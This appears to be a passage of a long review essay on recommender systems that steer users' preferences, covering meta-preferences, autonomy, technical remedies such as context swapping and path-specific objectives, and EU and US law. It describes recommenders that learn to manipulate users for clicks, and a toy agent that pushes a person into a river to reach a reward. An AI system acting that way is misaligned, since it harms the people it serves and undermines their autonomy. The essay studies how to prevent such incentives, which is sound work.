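*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that changing someone's preferences is acceptable only if the change respects their meta-preferences, meaning what they want their preferences to be. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them because he is missing so many dishes, so a recommender that left his tastes unchanged would be failing him. This approach can distinguish helping a listener come to like jazz from making a political moderate partisan, if the listener has always wanted to understand jazz and the moderate doesn't want to become partisan.

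People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call this kind of preference a preference-change preference in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A listener might be happy to discover jazz by exploring it, but object if she learned that software had arranged the discovery. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effects could ask for consent before changing someone, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

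Ashton and Franklin acknowledge the main objection: a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then have their permission for everything else. They don't know how easy this would be, but they expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, walking past a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy.

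The teenager's case is different because she may sincerely wish that she wanted food less and cared more about dieting. The app would then be giving her the preferences she wants to have, but that wish is itself part of the problem. We could instead ask what she would want if she were calm and fully informed. But Franklin and colleagues point out that choosing those conditions is itself a judgement about which preferences matter, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

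### The path without the recommender

People change regardless of what their feeds show them, so it seems fairer to compare a user with who she would have become without the app than with who she was before she used it. But "without the app" could mean several things. Carroll and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the comparison should be with random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. A moderate who becomes somewhat partisan on the app might have stayed moderate with a chronological feed and become even more partisan on a rival app. The app would then have harmed her compared with the chronological feed and protected her compared with the rival.

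The ideal comparison in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) is a person who can see everything on offer and has full control over how her preferences develop. Since no such person exists, the paper substitutes someone who receives random recommendations. This removes the influence of the ranking but not of the catalogue. Suppose 60 per cent of the videos on a platform are partisan because its old ranking system rewarded people for making them. A random feed will also be 60 per cent partisan, and someone who watches it for a year may change a great deal.

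Comparing a ranked feed with a random one also can't show whether the ranking's effects are good or bad. If people who use a random feed become slightly more hostile to their opponents each year, a ranker that prevented this would move them away from their "natural" path, as a good teacher would. Ashton and Franklin make a related criticism of the 2022 paper, that it penalises changes users would welcome.

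### Is it wrong to make someone predictable?

A feed could make a woman easier to predict without making her unhappy or misinformed. The argument that it has still wronged her rests on autonomy. Susser and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in describing an autonomous person as part-author of her own life. Other people always influence her, but she acts for reasons she can recognise and endorse as her own. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. If a company has adjusted the woman's tastes to suit its forecasts without telling her, it has taken over part of her role as author of her life.

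Predictability can't be wrong in itself, because settled commitments also make people predictable. If someone who orders steak on half her visits to a restaurant and a meatless dish on the other half becomes a vegetarian, the entropy of her choice between meat and no meat falls from 1 bit to 0. This doesn't mean she has lost control of her life. If she tossed a coin before every decision, her choices would be impossible to predict, but she would have less control over them.

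A compulsive gambler may be as predictable as a vegetarian, but the vegetarian would probably order different food if she changed her mind about eating animals, while the gambler goes on betting after he has decided to stop. Autonomy depends on whether people's behaviour still responds to their reasons. Log loss on a probe slate does not measure this, because it only measures how well a model predicts their choices. Researchers would have to give someone a new reason, for example by telling a viewer that her favourite channel had invented a story, and see whether her choices changed.

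Predictability can also be dangerous because of how other people use it. A betting company that can forecast when a gambler's resolve will fail can send him an offer at that moment. Susser and colleagues argue that the more a manipulator knows about someone's particular weaknesses, the more easily he can exploit them. But a friend could use the same forecast to call the gambler before he bets, so the harm depends on who has the forecast and what they want from him.

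Changing someone in order to make her predictable might still be wrong, but a selfish motive alone doesn't seem enough to make it so. A man who gets his friend interested in jazz so that he has company at concerts is acting selfishly, but he would presumably stop if she hated it. A system rewarded only for clicks would stop only if her dislike reduced clicks. Its choice doesn't depend on whether the change is good for her, so a good outcome is a matter of luck. This is a better reason to object to the strategy Russell describes than predictability itself.

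Susser and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate some interference in what they buy but should tolerate less in how they vote, because democratic institutions are supposed to reflect citizens' own decisions. This is a reason to treat the moderate differently from the listener, even if their preferences changed in the same way.

### The case for personalisation

Defenders of personalisation can point out that every feed influences people, because some item has to come first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make this point with a cafeteria, where people tend to take whatever food the staff put within easy reach. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and a list of the most popular songs favours whatever is already popular. If every ordering influences people, influence alone isn't a reason to object to a personalised one.

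Personalisation also has benefits, some of which come from changing people. A system that never changed anyone could not provide these. For example, the listener has gained a kind of music she loves, and a person who wants to learn mathematics can ask a recommender to make her keener on it.

The cafeteria example shows that every ordering has some influence, but it doesn't follow that all orderings are equally respectful. A cafeteria's layout is the same for everyone, and customers can see it. A personalised feed is different for each user and can respond to her particular weaknesses, and Susser and colleagues think this kind of targeting makes manipulation worse. A cafeteria that put cake in front of only those customers who were trying to give it up would need a better defence than that every layout has some influence.

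The claim that users choose personalisation is also weaker than it looks, since X's algorithmic feed was the default in 2023 and Twitter users had only slightly preferred the algorithm's selections. Even someone who deliberately chooses a personalised feed has only agreed to let it select items, which is different from agreeing to have their tastes changed. The listener liked every song that led to jazz, and the moderate may have clicked willingly on most of her clips, but nobody asked either of them whether they wanted to change.

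Asking the listener first would remove much of the objection to the music app. It could offer her a gradual introduction to jazz and let her stop at any time. Asking would help the teenager less, because she might well say yes if the photo app asked whether she wanted more dieting content.

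## Can design or law prevent it?

Engineers can weaken or remove a recommender system's incentive to change people, at least in simulations, but people may still change as a side effect of what they see. The most useful legal tool in the EU is the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, which applies regardless of anyone's intentions. But none of the main EU or US rules forbids making people more predictable, so regulators can act only where steering people causes a recognised harm or involves a feature that the law restricts.

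### Short-sighted systems and context swapping

The simplest remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it doesn't give up clicks today to gain more later. This doesn't stop drift, because the app that made a chess fan almost certain to click on chess was myopic throughout.

The way a company chooses between systems has to be short-sighted too. In one of their unit tests, Krueger and colleagues took learners that counted only the present reward and added an outer procedure that adjusted them to raise their total reward over an interval. The learners began to give up reward now for more later, but only if the interval was longer than one step. A month-long A/B test covers many steps. A company could instead judge new rankings by each user's first response, but it would then miss a ranking that bored people after a week.

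Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to deal with this problem. Suppose a company runs 20 rankers on 20 groups of users and moves every ranker to the next group each day. If one ranker loses clicks on Monday by showing its group unpopular partisan clips, another ranker gets the resulting extra clicks on Tuesday. The first ranker is then at a disadvantage when the company copies its best performers. The company needs more rankers than there are days between comparisons, or some rankers will return to a group in time to benefit from the changes they made to it.

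Context swapping reduced the undesirable behaviour in the unit tests almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping did not work well in the simulated news feed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran that simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) and found that swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first but led to more drift in the end. It eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often, which made the simulated users keener on those topics. Farquhar and colleagues add that each recommender eventually returns to every group, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

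### Ignoring clicks gained by changing people

Another approach is to let the system plan ahead without rewarding it for changing users' preferences. Everitt and colleagues suggested fitting a model of a user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the system for the clicks that the model predicts. For the viewer who clicks on 20 per cent of partisan clips at first and 80 per cent after seeing three, the frozen model predicts 2 clicks on ten partisan clips, however many she actually clicks on, and 5 on ten football or cookery videos. Changing her preferences would therefore not increase the system's reward.

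The model soon goes out of date, for example if an election gets the user interested in politics. Engineers could refit it every month, but a system that plans more than a month ahead could then gain by changing the user's preferences before the next refit. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that there is no "quick fix", because designers would have to know how preferences change naturally and how to tell those changes from tampering.

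Farquhar and colleagues offer a more general version, which they call a path-specific objective. It counts the reward that a recommendation brings directly and leaves out any reward that comes through changed preferences. In simplified notation, the system chooses the recommendation *a* that maximises

E[U(*a*, *Z*(*d*))]

where U is total reward, *d* is some default recommendation, and *Z*(*d*) is the preferences that the user would have developed with the default. Engineers can estimate *Z*(*d*) by simulating the user under a policy they trust, or by applying a rule for how tastes usually develop. They can also hold her preferences at their starting point, which gives the frozen model again.

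In a toy example, a software agent earns 1 point for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 by a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its training treats the person as still standing there no matter what the agent does. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Likewise, a recommender trained this way would show the viewer more politics after a friend got her interested, but it would not sacrifice clicks to create that interest itself.

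In the news feed simulation, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it. They reduced accuracy only a little and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter many different influences. But they also say the method could fail if the posts that interest someone most today happen to radicalise her, because a system with no incentive to change her would show them anyway. This is reallyeli's explanation of extreme content, and if it is right, a path-specific objective would do little about the problem.

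The objective is also hard to estimate in practice, because nobody can observe a user who saw one set of recommendations but developed the tastes she would have had with another. Over more than one step, engineers can't estimate it from experiments alone, so they need simulated users and have to trust that the simulation is accurate.

### Penalising changes in people

Penalised training lowers the system's reward for causing certain changes, so it can act against drift as well as planning. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* describes a system whose reward is the sum of three scores, which rate the items a user chooses by her current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. Moving her far from the last two lowers the reward, even if she is very happy with her feed.

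| Preferences used to judge the chosen items | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, penalised | Penalised, trained on a learned model of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| With random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 | 15.52 |

The penalised system got 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon system, but only about 8 per cent less than an ordinary myopic one. The rise in the combined score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the system to maximise that score. The last column matters more, because a real company can't observe people's preferences. For that column, the researchers trained a system on a model they had fitted to records of users' choices, and it did almost as well.

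The learned model was less reliable for evaluating systems. When the researchers trained an unpenalised system on the model and then used the same model to score it, the combined score was 7.17, compared with a true score of 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system first, but a company that used the model to set a pass mark might have approved a system that steers people. All of these results come from simulation.

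*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes separate limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences in total and in a single step, relative to a baseline policy. If researchers can't observe preferences directly, they can compare people's choices in a fixed situation, much like a probe slate. For example, a rule might allow a feed to move a viewer's chance of picking a partisan video by 2 percentage points a month and 10 in total. Such a rule would be fairly easy to check, but it would treat a new interest in jazz the same way as a new hatred of the other party, and someone would still have to choose the baseline.

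### Ranking by what people say they want

Companies have tested a milder remedy on real users, ranking items partly by survey answers. Meta asks some Facebook Reels viewers how well a video matches their interests and trains a model to predict how others would answer (*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). In its A/B test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction and watch time both rose in a seven-day test on a short-video platform.

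Ranking posts by users' survey answers should help if people are clicking on things they don't value. It does much less to prevent steering, because someone drawn into partisan video by the feed can truthfully say that partisan videos match her interests. Some surveys also directly serve the company's long-term goals. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to a platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers were better than clicks at predicting whether people came back the next day, and ranking by predicted answers raised retention in a 14-day test. A system that planned ahead to maximise this score would still gain by making people keener to return.

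A feed has less influence over answers people give in advance than over their clicks. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that reorders posts from X according to each user's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about her values. Clicking on angry posts doesn't change those answers, at least until she takes the questionnaire again. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants generally preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted over a baseline feed, though many preferred the baseline. Participants who specified their feed through a structured form showed no clear preference between that feed and the baseline.

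In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young Americans who engaged with low-quality news despite saying they wanted better. When these participants built a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable sources than those in an engagement-based feed. This is weak evidence about what they would read themselves, since choosing for someone else involves no temptation.

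A platform can improve its ranking without losing much of its users' time. When Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

User controls are the other remedy already in use. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts that had shown an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's viewing history onto several new accounts to compare different responses from the same starting point. Marking videos "Not Interested" usually reduced the topic more than skipping them did, but users have to open the share menu or hold a finger down on the video to reach that button. When the accounts started watching the topic again,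 it often came to dominate their feeds, though less often for betting than for cooking or fitness.

That is reasonable for someone who has taken up cooking again, but bad for a gambler who lapses. Controls also work only if the user wants to resist. A moderate who has become partisan has no reason to tell the app that partisan clips don't interest her.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, and its definition of AI includes software that generates recommendations. Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a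 way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", it covers effects as well as aims, so it may apply to a system that steers people without anyone intending it. In guidelines issued in February 2025, which don't bind the courts, the European Commission said that a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques in training. The Commission also treated personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion where the algorithm is transparent and users have control. An ordinary feed is therefore probably legal, but one that had learned to exploit people might not be.

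Proving a breach would be hard. For the moderate who became partisan, a regulator would need evidence of what she would have done with a different feed. A randomised comparison could provide that evidence for a group, but not for her alone. The regulator would also have to show significant harm, so a system that turned her into a highly predictable viewer of chess videos would almost certainly be legal, even if it had planned the change.

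A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It fits the anxious 15-year-old and her dieting pictures better, because it doesn't require a purposefully manipulative technique. The regulator would still have to prove that the app exploited her age, distorted her behaviour, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm.

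### The Digital Services Act

Regulators can more easily prove breaches of Articles 27 and 38 of the Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria and, if they offer several ranking options, to let users switch between them easily. A company could comply by disclosing that it ranks videos by expected viewing time, without knowing whether this ranking changes people. Article 38 requires an option without profiling, which *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes as roughly a non-personalised recommender. A regulator only has to show that the option is missing or doesn't work. But the option protects only users who choose it, and even they may keep the opinions they formed and the accounts they followed before switching.

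Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breached these articles (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The case concerns how the feed uses what people have watched to repeatedly recommend similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission objects that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or do enough to reduce it.

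The Digital Services Act covers unintended steering better than the AI Act does. In TikTok's case, the Commission has to establish that the design creates a risk and that the company's response was inadequate, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone at TikTok intended to harm teenagers. The risk must be one that the Digital Services Act recognises, such as harm to mental health, minors or elections, and greater predictability is not on that list.

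The Act would also let regulators investigate whether a system is optimised to change people. Under Article 40, the Commission can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system. It could ask how far into the future the model counts rewards, and whether the company kept a ranking that lost clicks at first but gained them later.

Routine audits are unlikely to uncover this. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first annual audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the Act. Auditors used inconsistent methods borrowed from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, and the Act sets no specific standard of evidence. Platforms' explanations may also be wrong. The paper cites a study of certain TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok said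 it had shown them 34 per cent of their videos because they had commented on similar ones. Solarova and colleagues recommend testing algorithms with simulated users, which would reveal what a feed shows but not how it changes real people.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission had already issued a preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 over infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The company could be fined up to 6 per cent of its parent's global turnover, or about $11 billion if the parent reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*). The November finding was the fifth against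 TikTok, and Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences.

A fix that looks sensible can backfire, as the bedtime reminders on a Chinese video platform did. Luo and colleagues advise platforms to judge such measures by their long-term effects on the whole system, because the algorithm learns from how people respond to them. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that lasting change will take binding design rules rather than quick fixes.

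### Consumer law and feeds for minors

Such rules could come from the planned Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to update EU consumer law on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted the public on it in 2025. Whether a commercial practice is lawful under existing consumer law depends largely on its likely effect on consumers, whatever the trader intended. If the new act applies the same test to feeds, it could cover unintended steering, but a regulator would probably still have to show that the practice distorts people's choices.

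In 2024, New York and California passed laws to protect minors by restricting "addictive feeds", which broadly means feeds that select or rank material shared by users, based on information about the viewer or her device. A platform needs a parent's consent to give a minor such a feed, with exceptions such as posts from accounts she has chosen to follow. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block California's restrictions on feeds.

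Under these laws, a regulator has to show that the platform used a minor's data to rank her feed without the required consent or age checks. It doesn't have to prove intent, harm or any change in the user. The laws would stop a photo app from learning that a particular 15-year-old lingers on dieting pictures. But they cover only material that users create or share, so they would probably not apply to a music app that used her listening history to lead her from pop to jazz. A feed that showed every teenager the most popular dieting pictures could also be legal, and the laws wouldn't protect adults.
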